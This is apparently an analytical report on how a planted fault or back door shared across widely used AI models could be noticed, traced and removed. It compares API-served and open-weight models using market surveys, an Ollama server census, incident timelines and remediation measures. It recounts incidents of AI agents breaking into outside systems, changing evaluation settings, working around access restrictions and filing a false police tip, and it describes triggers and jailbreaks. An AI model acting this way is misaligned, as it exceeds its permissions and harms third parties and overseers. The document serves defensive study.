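A VentureBeat survey produced yet another ranking. Marshall (2026), *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports that, of 162 businesses that named their main platform for building and running agents in August, 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic. Platform choice is more closely related to privileged access than spending is, though the platform that runs an agent and the model that supplies its commands may come from different companies.

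Ramp's figures are the most useful for estimating a block, because they count organisations. Kharazian found that in October 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Ramp sells payment services, so it has less of a stake in which developer leads. Its data cover more than 70,000 US businesses. IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026) notes that these businesses are generally smaller than average. A business counts as a customer however little it uses the model.

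Only 56.8% of the businesses paid for any AI, so at least 28.6% must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. A business that paid both could belong to two blocks, one for each provider's model. Its privilege weight in each block should cover only the agents that run on that block's model, or the same access will count twice.

A provider's market share is also an upper limit on the block for any one of its models. Anthropic's customers use several models, and a fault in one may be absent from another. But over two-fifths of businesses pay one company, so a single widely used snapshot could still form a very large block.

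### The open-weight share

Estimates of how much businesses use open-weight models range from a few percent to well over half, depending on the measure. In Vercel's monthly reports on its gateway, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 29% in June (*Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*, 2026) and 36% a month later. The investor Tunguz found open models well ahead on OpenRouter, but Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* shows them as a minor product.

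| Producer | What the figure counts | Open-weight share | Producer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Tokens used by US businesses, September 2026 | 19% | Invests in Anthropic |
| Vercel | Tokens on its own gateway, July 2026 | 36% | Sells the gateway |
| Tunguz | Tokens on OpenRouter that belong to a named model, 2026 | 69.1% | Invests in technology companies |
| Ramp | Businesses that spend on AI, August 2026 | 6.4%, by proxy | Sells payment services |

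OpenRouter and Vercel's gateway attract developers who want to switch between models, including cheap ones, so their customers are not typical. Usage on OpenRouter has leaned towards open models for some time. 吕 (2026) reported in *美国企业支付开源模型费用89%流向中国* that, by 1 November, Chinese models, many of them open, had processed more tokens there than American ones for 27 weeks in a row.

Ramp's figure is a proxy because it counts businesses that pay a platform serving many models. Some of these businesses use only the platform's closed models, so Ramp thinks the true share is lower. But the figure also leaves out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines or on rented servers, and companies that buy a product without knowing that it contains an open model, so the true share could instead be higher.

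With that caution, Ramp's data allow a rough estimate. Of every 1,000 businesses, about 448 pay Anthropic, and 36 use a platform that may serve them open models. Suppose all 448 use one Claude snapshot with 95% survival, and all 36 use one open lineage with 100% survival. With equal privilege, the blocks are about 426 and 36. For the open-weight block to be larger, its agents would need about 12 times as much privilege, or fewer than 38 of the 448 businesses would have to use the faulty Claude snapshot. The single-snapshot assumption favors the API block, but the assumptions about open weights are also generous. Closing the gap would take a large amount of local use that the data don't count.

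Spending on open-weight models is very concentrated. 观察者网 reports from Menlo's survey that Moonshot's Kimi models receive 61% of US business spending on open models, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11%, Llama 7% and Qwen 3%. The leading lineage's share of spending is larger than the half-market share assumed in the invented example.

In the same survey, only 10% of AI developers did their own further training on a model, up from 6% a year earlier. Most open-weight copies in business use therefore probably keep a fault that was present at release, unless compression disturbs it, so the 60% survival rate in the example may be too low.

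But the leading open model changes often. Tunguz describes MiniMax and Kimi replacing DeepSeek as the leaders on OpenRouter, followed by newer models from other Chinese developers. According to Vercel's *AI Gateway production index*, customers show no loyalty to particular developers of open models, and its high-volume workloads use more than 30 models on average. So a block built on one open lineage can shrink within months as customers switch models, though agents that nobody has updated stay in it.

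### Coding and IT agents

Coding agents matter most to the privilege weights, because they often need to run commands to test their code. Businesses also spend the most on them. Menlo Ventures estimates the market for AI coding tools at $34.0 billion in 2026. Citing the same study, Rojas (2026) reports in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took $24.0 billion of this, or 70%, up from about $1 billion the year before. In Ramp's data, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Kharazian could assign to a department in October.

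Some of the remaining spending on coding tools goes to products built on open models. Independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition received $10.1 billion, and Cursor has built a coding model on Kimi. A business that buys such a product may be part of Kimi's block without having chosen an open model. But even if every independent coding tool ran on Kimi, which is far from the case, together they would receive less than half as much spending as Claude Code and Codex.

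Administration agents, which handle jobs such as resetting accounts and changing settings, may need even broader rights. The nearest figure is for AI bought by IT departments, a $1.6 billion market. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), a summary of Menlo's report, says ServiceNow has 91% of that market, but Menlo's own list of findings attributes the 91% to established software companies as a group. In either case, the product's name does not identify the model it uses, and a supplier could move all of its customers from one model to another.

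Spending on agents does not measure their access. One company might confine a coding agent to a disposable copy of its software, while another pays the same subscription and gives the same agent credentials for its live database. The first deployment might get a weight of 0.05 and the second a weight of 1. To estimate a block properly, a researcher would need to survey what each agent's account can read, change and run, and which model controls it.

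### The census of exposed Ollama servers

The largest public count of open-weight installations comes from servers that their owners left reachable from the internet. In *Silent Brothers*, SentinelLABS describes how it worked with the internet-scanning company Censys to study computers running Ollama, a free program for using language models on one's own hardware. By default, Ollama answers only requests from the computer it runs on. Changing one setting opens it to everyone, often with no password.

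Over 293 days the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 servers in 130 countries. China had about 30% of the servers and the United States just over 20%, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*. The servers belonged to 4,032 separately run networks, but their owners chose similar models. Meta's Llama was the most common family, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma2, whether the researchers counted servers, observations or days online. 40,694 servers had both Llama and Qwen2.

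The researchers also found that 48% of servers used Q4_K_M, a compression format that stores most weights in roughly four bits each instead of the usual 16. SentinelLABS warns that a flaw in how models in this format process certain tokens could affect much of the network at once. This risk is separate from the risk of shared model families. A bug in the software that reads the format can affect both a Llama and a Gemma model, and a software update could fix it. But sharing a format does not give the two models the same dispositions, so a fault that compression activates in Llama would threaten only the servers running that Llama model.

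More than 48% of the servers advertised tool use, and SentinelLABS considers these exposed servers the most serious risk in the network. It also found that 22% had models that accept images, which an attacker can use to pass hidden instructions, and that at least 201 had a standard system prompt that removes safety restrictions.

A server advertising tool use is weak evidence that its model has privileged access. The server's reply shows only that the model can request tools, not what access, if any, those tools have. A hobbyist's laptop and a company's server with administrator rights could give the same reply to a scan.

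SentinelLABS calls the overall pattern a "governance inversion". Rules for AI services usually assume that one company runs the service and can watch its users, enforce its terms and cut off abusers. With the exposed servers, responsibility and control are spread across thousands of owners, while the models and their dispositions come from a few developers. The researchers could not identify the type of network for 16% to 19% of the servers, depending on the method.

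The headline number overstates how many servers were running at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while the 13% that appeared more than 100 times, about 23,000 servers, produced nearly 76% of all observations. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) found Ollama on 21,100 machines on a single day in September 2025, or about 10,600 after removing those that looked like decoys set up to attract attackers. Censys then sent two simple questions to each, and only about 1,500 answered at least one.

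Many of the machines may not belong to businesses. By one classification, 56% were on fixed-line telecoms networks, which include home internet connections. By another, 32% were with large cloud companies and 32% were in the telecoms and residential group. A single organisation can also own many servers. However, the scan could not find companies that ran Ollama on its default setting or behind a firewall, and these may include the companies whose agents hold the most valuable access.

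SentinelLABS and Censys both sell security products, and Censys ends its article by recommending its own platform for finding exposed servers. Both benefit commercially if the danger seems large, though they published the figures that qualify it. The census is good evidence that people who run small models themselves mostly use models from a few lineages. It does not include the number of organisations or the privilege weights in the formula, so the 175,108 servers cannot be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's business customers.

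The census and Menlo's survey also rank model families differently. Llama is the most common family on the exposed servers in the census, but it receives 7% of business spending on open models in Menlo's survey. Kimi receives 61% of that spending and is not among the top three families in the census. A fault in Llama would therefore reach a rather different group of users than a fault in Kimi.

### The provider's own foothold

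The formula so far includes only the organisations that buy a model. With an API-served model, the provider also has indirect access to all of them, because their agents run the commands its machines return. Anyone who controlled those machines could send the online shop's agent a command of their own, which would run with whatever permissions the shop had granted.

Several groups of people and machines can gain that control. Some of the provider's staff can change the weights, the system prompt or the routing, and one of them could make a mistake, take a bribe or act under pressure. An outside attacker who broke into the serving system could make the same changes, much as attackers can tamper with software updates. A government can also work through the provider, as the United States did in June with Fable 5. IT之家 reports that Fable 5 returned to service only on 1 July.

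A company that sells coding agents has good reason to use them on its own software, including the code that trains and serves its models. If these internal copies have the same fault as the customers' copies, a trigger could also make them tamper with the system that serves every customer.

This could extend the damage beyond the faulty model's own customers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the provider in the earlier example also sells a sound model to 600 other organisations with equal privilege. If the faulty internal copies had a 10% chance of gaining control of the serving system, this would add an expected 60 to the 380 already counted.

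OpenAI's agents have already escaped their limits, including restrictions inside the company. In July 2026 they attacked Hugging Face, an incident Axios mentions in a report on the dispute over open models. OpenAI also disclosed that five of its agents had run commands on its research computers and changed evaluation settings. Those computers do not serve customers, so the agents were still some way from the control described here.

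A provider is easier to defend than thousands of separate organisations because it can assign a full-time security team to one set of systems. SentinelLABS draws this contrast between providers and the exposed Ollama servers, many of which had no access controls. Good defences make a takeover less likely, but they don't reduce the number of customers it would affect.

Renting an open-weight model does not remove this kind of dependence. An inference host returns the commands for all of its customers' agents, so it can have a foothold in those agents whichever model lineage they use. A gateway that passes requests to many models is in a similar position, even when the models are closed. In Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 96.4% of businesses that used a model-serving platform also used OpenAI or Anthropic. These businesses give a foothold to an intermediary as well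 as to the provider.

When an organisation runs downloaded weights on its own machines, no outside company chooses its agent's commands from day to day. The developer could have planted a fault before release, and an intruder at Hugging Face could replace the file for later downloads, but neither can alter a copy the organisation already has.

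## How a shared fault is noticed

Suppose the planted phrase makes the shop's coding agent open a back door. Someone at the shop first has to notice something odd, such as an account that nobody remembers creating, and report it. Someone else then has to connect the report with similar events at other organisations. Finally, an investigator has to show that the events were caused by the model and not by each organisation's own settings. Connecting the events is easier when the model is served through an API, because one company handles everyone's requests. Outsiders can test the cause more easily if the model is open-weight, because the file doesn't change.

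### From an odd event to a shared fault

A rare fault is hard to recognise from inside one organisation. As an invented example, suppose it appears in one session in 10,000, and the shop's agent runs 500 sessions a month. The chance that it appears at the shop in a given month is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%. If 400 organisations use the model at the same rate, the fault will appear about 20 times that month, nearly always at different organisations. Each case will look like a one-off to whoever finds it, if anyone does. An engineer might assume a colleague had left the strange account there and delete it.

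An investigator can look for the cause by replaying the recorded session and changing one thing at a time. If the back door still opens with a different system prompt and different tools, but not with an unrelated model, the original model is the likely cause. One run without the fault proves little, because sampling makes the behaviour vary. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, the investigator needs 14 runs if it appears in 20% of them and 299 if it appears in 1%. If nobody kept the exact input, the investigator has to guess what triggered the fault.

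A fault can also result from the model and the local settings together. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests, all built by the same partner company. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the real internet. Because all four cases involved both Claude and the same partner, comparing them cannot separate the model's influence from that of the set-up. That would require running other models in the faulty set-up and Claude in different ones.

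### What an API provider can see

When the shop reports its back door, the provider of an API-served model can search its records for the same phrase in other customers' sessions. The records may include the code file the agent read, the system prompt and the command the model returned. The provider can count how often the harmful command followed the phrase and check whether one snapshot or several produced it. It could find the other 19 events even if none of those customers had noticed anything.

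Some traffic is missing from these records. Under a no-retention contract, the provider does not store a customer's requests and answers. It may still run automatic checks on them as they pass through, but it cannot search them later for a phrase that nobody suspected at the time. Another company can also hold the traffic, as AWS does with requests to Claude on Bedrock. Organisations with sensitive systems have the strongest reasons to choose such terms, so the provider may see little of the traffic from agents whose access is especially dangerous.

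The provider also sees little of what happens inside a customer's systems. It sees the command the model wrote and whatever output the agent program sends back. If the command creates an account, the provider may not learn whether the server refused the command, whether an engineer had approved it, or who later used the account. A request for routine maintenance at one company may look the same as a request that is part of an intrusion at another.

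In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) compare the monitoring of open-weight and API-served models. The framework comes from Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the developer of the open GLM models. Tse and colleagues accept that API providers can monitor usage, but say the providers have a narrow view of what customers do with the models.

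### Incidents found months later

A company can have complete records of an incident and still take months to notice it. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts released in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September.

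The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of it nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI wrote in the email that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, but that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

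OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach, and then at least 29 more to report it. Faster detection would have shortened only the first delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

Claude's false police tip took about as long to come to light. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October. Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than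 two months to discover the tip, which would mean that most of the delay came before the company knew.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the company found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Claude's false police tip | 18 July | More than two months later | 7 October |
| The fourth of Claude's security-test incidents | January | August | By 9 September |

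The victim of an incident may notice it before the company that runs the agent does. People familiar with the investigation into the Hugging Face break-in told reporters that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only well after the threat was over and the FBI had learned of it. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* puts the delay at a week.

OpenAI disclosed that break-in on 21 July. In response, Anthropic began reviewing its own records and found three similar cases of unauthorised access by Claude, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*.

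Even this deliberate search, in which Anthropic used an AI agent to look through about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff came across that set, which contained the fourth incident, in August while preparing transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe. The second search is more reassuring than the first, but it also depended on Anthropic's choice of warning signs.

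A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a group of milder incidents. In some, Claude had worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. In others, it had submitted a sensitive form or exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that most of these were forms of "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. Anthropic thus connected events on unrelated websites and attributed them largely to one disposition. It did not name the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Without the names, outsiders will find it harder to check the connection or match these incidents with their own.

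The Medicare breach and the police tip came from the companies' own agents rather than customers' deployments, and the Medicare agent lacked safeguards that public models usually have. The delays in noticing these incidents are therefore poor estimates of how long a fault in customers' agents would go unnoticed. A provider usually has fuller records of its own tests than of its customers' work, which should make its own incidents easier to find. But a customer's engineer might notice damage to the shop's software, while nobody in Philadelphia had reason to suspect that an AI company's agent was using the tip form.

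### Which version was running?

Customers who want to compare incidents themselves need to know which version of the model each of them was using. This may be unclear if they used an alias, because the provider can point the alias to a newer snapshot. The provider can also change the system prompt, filters or routing without changing the weights.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) rated how openly nine API providers and seven inference hosts disclose such changes. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions worth up to 37 points in total, which they answered using public documents and ordinary API access. The average score was 16.4 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8.

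All nine providers offered dated or otherwise versioned model names, but only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. DeepSeek kept the alias deepseek-chat for 19 months while documenting ten releases under it. Only two of the nine marked safety-relevant changes in their release notes.

No provider let outsiders confirm that the model being served was the one in its published safety evaluation. Anthropic came closest by naming a fixed snapshot that customers could also call, but customers still had to trust that the weights, system prompt and filters in service matched those the company had evaluated. OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 used general names for the tested models and did not specify their dated snapshots.

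This becomes a practical problem when two customers see different results. Suppose the shop's agent opens a back door in March, and in May a second shop tests the same code file under the same alias and sees nothing wrong. The provider may have changed the model, or the second shop's system prompt may have prevented the fault. The second shop can copy the first one's prompt and repeat the test many times to allow for random variation in sampling. But if it can't run the March model again, it can't tell whether the fault has gone or was never in the model. Recording a dated snapshot narrows the possibilities, though the filters and routing around it may still have changed.

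Companies also serve the same model in different ways. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applied a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API did not. Of the seven hosts, only Together AI disclosed how far it had compressed each model. It gave the number format it used for gpt-oss-120b, while Groq served the same weights without disclosing the format. Customers who rent an open-weight model can therefore be as unsure of what they are running as those who use a closed one.

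Contracts can also make shared faults harder to notice. Six of the nine providers either prohibited benchmarking or had broad terms against building competing products that could discourage it. Cohere prohibited benchmarking, although it had the highest percentage score on the Scorecard because two questions did not apply to it. A group of customers might need legal advice before systematically comparing a model's behaviour.

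The Scorecard measures disclosure, so a low score does not show that a provider changes its models often or secretly. One researcher did the scoring and the other audited the evidence, so the scores may depend partly on their judgement. A provider may know which version handled a request even if its customers do not. The missing information most hampers outsiders, including customers who want to check the provider's explanation of an incident.

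### Testing and inspecting open weights

Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, addresses the problem by identifying each version of a model with a content hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if the files change. A customer who has recorded the hash can later confirm that the model is identical to the one in an earlier test.

Anyone who has downloaded a model can make the same comparison. If the two shops run open weights, they can compare file hashes to check whether they have the same version. In May, the second shop can then rerun the March incident on the March model as often as it likes, without the developer's help. It still needs the first shop's prompt, settings and serving software, which the weights file doesn't contain.

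With the weights, the investigator can also look inside the model. Tse and colleagues point out that some research on a model's internal workings needs direct access to its parameters, which an API alone does not give. The investigator can see which internal patterns become active when the agent reads the planted phrase, then suppress them to find out whether the back-door command disappears. They can also compress or fine-tune a copy and test it again to check for faults that stay dormant in the original file. Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled this kind of independent safety research on a model near the frontier.

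People who can test a model file may still not find its fault. A test for insecure code will miss a back door triggered only by a particular phrase, unless the test happens to include that phrase. Tse and colleagues warn that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model that passes a test may still show the fault when it works as an agent. They also caution that outside scrutiny helps only if people have the skills and coordination to act on what they find.

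Connecting events is the hardest part of noticing a shared fault in an open-weight model. In the earlier example, 20 organisations might each see the fault once, and no company would hold the records of all 20. gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million monthly downloads from Hugging Face, and developers generally cannot monitor what happens to such models after they are downloaded (Casper et al.). If the shop warns the developer, the developer can test the published file but cannot search the other 19 companies' sessions. It may have to publish the trigger and hope that they check.

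### Fingerprints and tracing derivatives

Once somebody has confirmed a fault in a base model, users of its derivatives need to find out whether those models share it. A product's name may not reveal its base model, so researchers have developed ways to identify a model's lineage from the model itself.

A developer can put a fingerprint in the weights before release. One way is to train the model to give an unusual answer to a secret phrase. An investigator who knows the phrase can try it on a suspect product, even through an API. This fingerprint works much like a planted trigger, except that the response is harmless, and later training may weaken it just as it may weaken a trigger. Another way is to add a faint pattern of numerical noise to the weights, which an investigator can detect only with access to the weights themselves.

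Marks on a model's output are less durable. Casper and colleagues write that some watermarks are added by the software that picks each token, so anyone running the model can turn them off. They cite tests by Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) in which current watermarks for identifying a model's text could become undetectable after common changes to the model, such as compression, fine-tuning and merging. Some fingerprints in the weights are harder to remove, but distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them.

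Tracing a model by its heritage requires no mark, because fine-tuning usually leaves most of a model's weights close to their starting values. An investigator can compare two weight files and test statistically whether the models were trained independently. Casper and colleagues report that this takes little computation for one pair. If the shop has the weights, it could quickly check whether its agent's model descends from a particular version of Llama.

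Finding every derivative is much harder. Charting the whole of Hugging Face with current methods would take millions of comparisons, and thousands of new models may be added in a day. Most methods assume a model has a single parent, so they work poorly on merged models. They are also poor at tracing distillation between models with different designs, although Casper and colleagues mention a newer method that uses a model's outputs and might help. A developer who wants to hide a model's origin can make all of this harder.

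Even a correct family tree of models can only suggest which ones to test for the fault, because some derivatives may have lost it and some unrelated models may have acquired it.

Few developers appear to prepare for tracing before release. Casper and colleagues found no mention of provenance methods in the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. They caution that developers may use unreported methods. Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained could be stronger evidence, but producing it for a large model currently takes too much computing.

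### Indirect monitoring

When developers have no records of how people use an open model, Tse and colleagues suggest that they watch for abuse of similar API models, examine derivatives on public sites, and share warnings with other organisations. For example, if an API provider finds that a certain phrase makes its agents open back doors, researchers can try that phrase on open models, especially any that were distilled from the provider's model.

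An inference host can search the traffic it keeps, much as an API provider can, but that traffic comes only from its own customers. Internet scans like the census of Ollama servers can locate exposed copies of a model family, but they do not show whether an agent has misbehaved.

Tse and colleagues give no detection rates for these indirect methods and describe monitoring of open-weight models after release as underdeveloped. People can use the methods to discover a kind of misuse and then test for it, but not to establish how many organisations it has affected. A company that runs its own copy of a model therefore depends heavily on its own logs. If it records its agent's inputs, commands and model hash, it can check a warning from elsewhere against what the agent did.

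## How a provider corrects or shuts off an API model

A provider that has traced a fault to an API-served model can act on its own machines without waiting for customers to install anything. If the planted phrase is making coding agents open back doors, the provider might block the phrase that same evening, but the disposition would stay in the weights until the provider replaced them. Remediation, the process from noticing a shared fault to removing it from the copies in use, may therefore need a quick measure to limit the damage and a slower one to deal with the cause.

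### Measures from fastest to slowest

| Measure | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend an account | All use of the model through that account | The fault, for every other customer |
| Change a filter or system prompt | Most requests or answers that fit a known pattern | The fault in the weights, and triggers the change misses |
| Route requests to another model | The faulty model's part in those requests | Any fault the second model shares |
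| Return to an earlier snapshot | Faults that later updates introduced | Older faults in the same lineage |
| Withdraw the model | All new output from it on the provider's service | Copies elsewhere, and customers without a working agent |
| Retrain it | The disposition itself, if the training works | Remnants of the fault, and perhaps new faults |

Suspending an account takes the least preparation because the provider only has to reject requests that carry the account's key. Suspension is appropriate when a customer deliberately misuses the model, but it is a poor response to a shared fault. The shop whose agent opened the back door did nothing wrong, and suspending its account would leave every other customer exposed to the same phrase.

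A filter can protect all customers at once. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes a filtering system at Cisco. When analysts there learn of a new attack, they first write a rule that matches its text, using YARA, a tool originally designed to identify malware. They test the rule on stored prompts to check that it doesn't block legitimate ones, then release it. They also generate variations on the attack to train a detection model, which takes longer but catches more rewordings.

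A retrained detection model may block inputs that the previous version allowed, so Swanda and colleagues test each new version without letting it block anything, release it to customers gradually, and keep the old version ready. Agents remain exposed during the time these precautions take.

A provider can also add an instruction to the system prompt, for example to ignore commands in code comments. This is quick, but it helps only if the model follows the instruction, and a planted trigger may override it.

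Routing requests to a second model works only if that model lacks the fault. A model from the same lineage may have it too, and a weaker model may do the customer's work badly. Returning to an earlier snapshot cannot remove a fault that was already in the base model.

Withdrawal comes late in the table because it ends everyone's work with the model, although a provider can carry it out within hours. Retraining is the slowest measure and the only one that changes the disposition. A provider that knows the trigger can train against it directly. This should work better than the harmless fine-tuning in the Qwen experiments, which only weakened planted triggers. The provider then has to test whether the fault is gone or only harder to find.

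### What a shut-off leaves behind

Withdrawing a model, like revoking an agent's key, does not undo what the agent has already done. If the shop's agent has created a second administrator account and copied that account's access key into a script that runs every night, the script keeps running because it doesn't need a model. Anyone else who has the account's key can also use it until the shop revokes it.

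Some agent programs switch to another model when the first is unavailable. The second model would then receive the earlier conversation, including whatever instructions led to the back door, and might continue the work under the same account. The shop therefore has to stop the agent program even after the provider shuts off the first model.

Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft. It lets an operator halt one request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but a key that the agent has passed to an outside system, or an account that nobody knows about, would be harder to block.

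A sudden stop can also do damage. An agent stopped while moving customer records between two databases might leave half of them in each, and the shop's engineers would have to finish or reverse the job without the agent.

### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, its chat service, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as it should.

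OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which reduced much of the harm, and began rolling back to the previous version on Monday. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported on Tuesday 29 April that OpenAI had finished the rollback for free users overnight and expected to finish it for paying users later that day. The faulty update was in service for about five days, and the first partial fix came after about three.

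The rollback worked because OpenAI had a sound earlier version to return to. It did not repair the training process that had produced the fault, so the company had to change its training and testing separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

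Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had begun to flatter them, but a rare fault in an agent might go unnoticed for much longer.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic's Fable 5 is an example of an API model that was withdrawn. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but with strong safeguards for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The main dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and an earlier company statement.

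| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm Eastern time | Anthropic receives the US directive, and disables both models for all customers that day |
| 26 June | The government approves the return of Mythos 5 for some US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5, starting with its own services |

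The directive covered only foreign nationals, inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News and time-stamped 10:29 that night, suggests the shut-off took about five hours at most. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

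The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic responded with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for harmful content. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic described no change to Fable 5's weights.

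The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the limit still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It had already made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the restored model worse, with more restrictions on coding and refusals of basic biology questions.

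Even a low rate of false alarms matters when most requests are harmless. Suppose a million requests include ten harmful ones. A filter that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would stop about ten harmful requests and 5,000 harmless ones. If the user is running an agent, each false alarm could interrupt its job or switch it to a weaker model halfway through.

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in showing that the finding was minor. If its results are right, the shut-off removed one source of an ability that people could still get from other models, including Kimi K2.7, whose downloaded copies nobody could withdraw.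 Sending blocked requests to Opus 4.8 would also have done little to prevent this task, since Opus 4.8 could do it in Anthropic's tests.

Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. That is a poor measure of how long the repair took, because Anthropic was also negotiating with the government and has not said when the classifier was ready.

The case is better evidence about the speed of a shut-off than about correcting a misaligned model. A classifier can check a user's request for signs of a jailbreak, but a misaligned coding agent might plant a back door after an ordinary request, such as an engineer asking it to repair the payment page. The classifier would then have to detect the harm in the agent's commands, and blocking those commands would still leave the model misaligned.

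### Copies that a provider cannot easily reach

Some customers pin their agents to one snapshot so that the agents' behaviour doesn't change unexpectedly. Suppose 250 of a provider's 400 customers reach a faulty snapshot through an alias, and the other 150 name it in their settings. If the provider points the alias to a corrected model, the 250 get the correction at once. The others keep the fault until they change their settings or the provider retires the snapshot. A filter can cover both groups, because the provider can still change the software around a pinned model's weights.

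Pinning would have protected the same 150 customers if the new snapshot had been the faulty one. A provider could reduce the conflict by letting customers stay on old snapshots but reserving the right to withdraw one in an emergency.

Anthropic could cut off Fable 5 even though cloud companies resold it, but restoring access through them took longer. It announced that its own services would resume on 1 July, but promised customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry only that access would follow as quickly as possible. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, their access returned soon afterwards. A cloud company that runs the model may also have to install a new filter itself, so the provider's own customers could receive a correction first.

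A provider cannot reach closed weights on an isolated network. Whether a provider could remotely shut off a model on such a network became a legal issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic told the courts

The department at first argued that Anthropic's remote access was a danger. In a 17 March filing, described in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, its lawyers repeated the internal memorandum's warning that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during military operations. The memorandum, as quoted by the US District Court for the Northern District of California, also warned of possible "drift", in which Claude would degrade as Anthropic introduced new data.

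In its *Brief of Petitioner*, filed in April 2026, Anthropic denied having a "kill switch". It accepted that it can influence the model before deployment, but pointed out that the government tests and approves every version. The argument that a deployed model might drift failed in California, where Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that such a model cannot change on its own.

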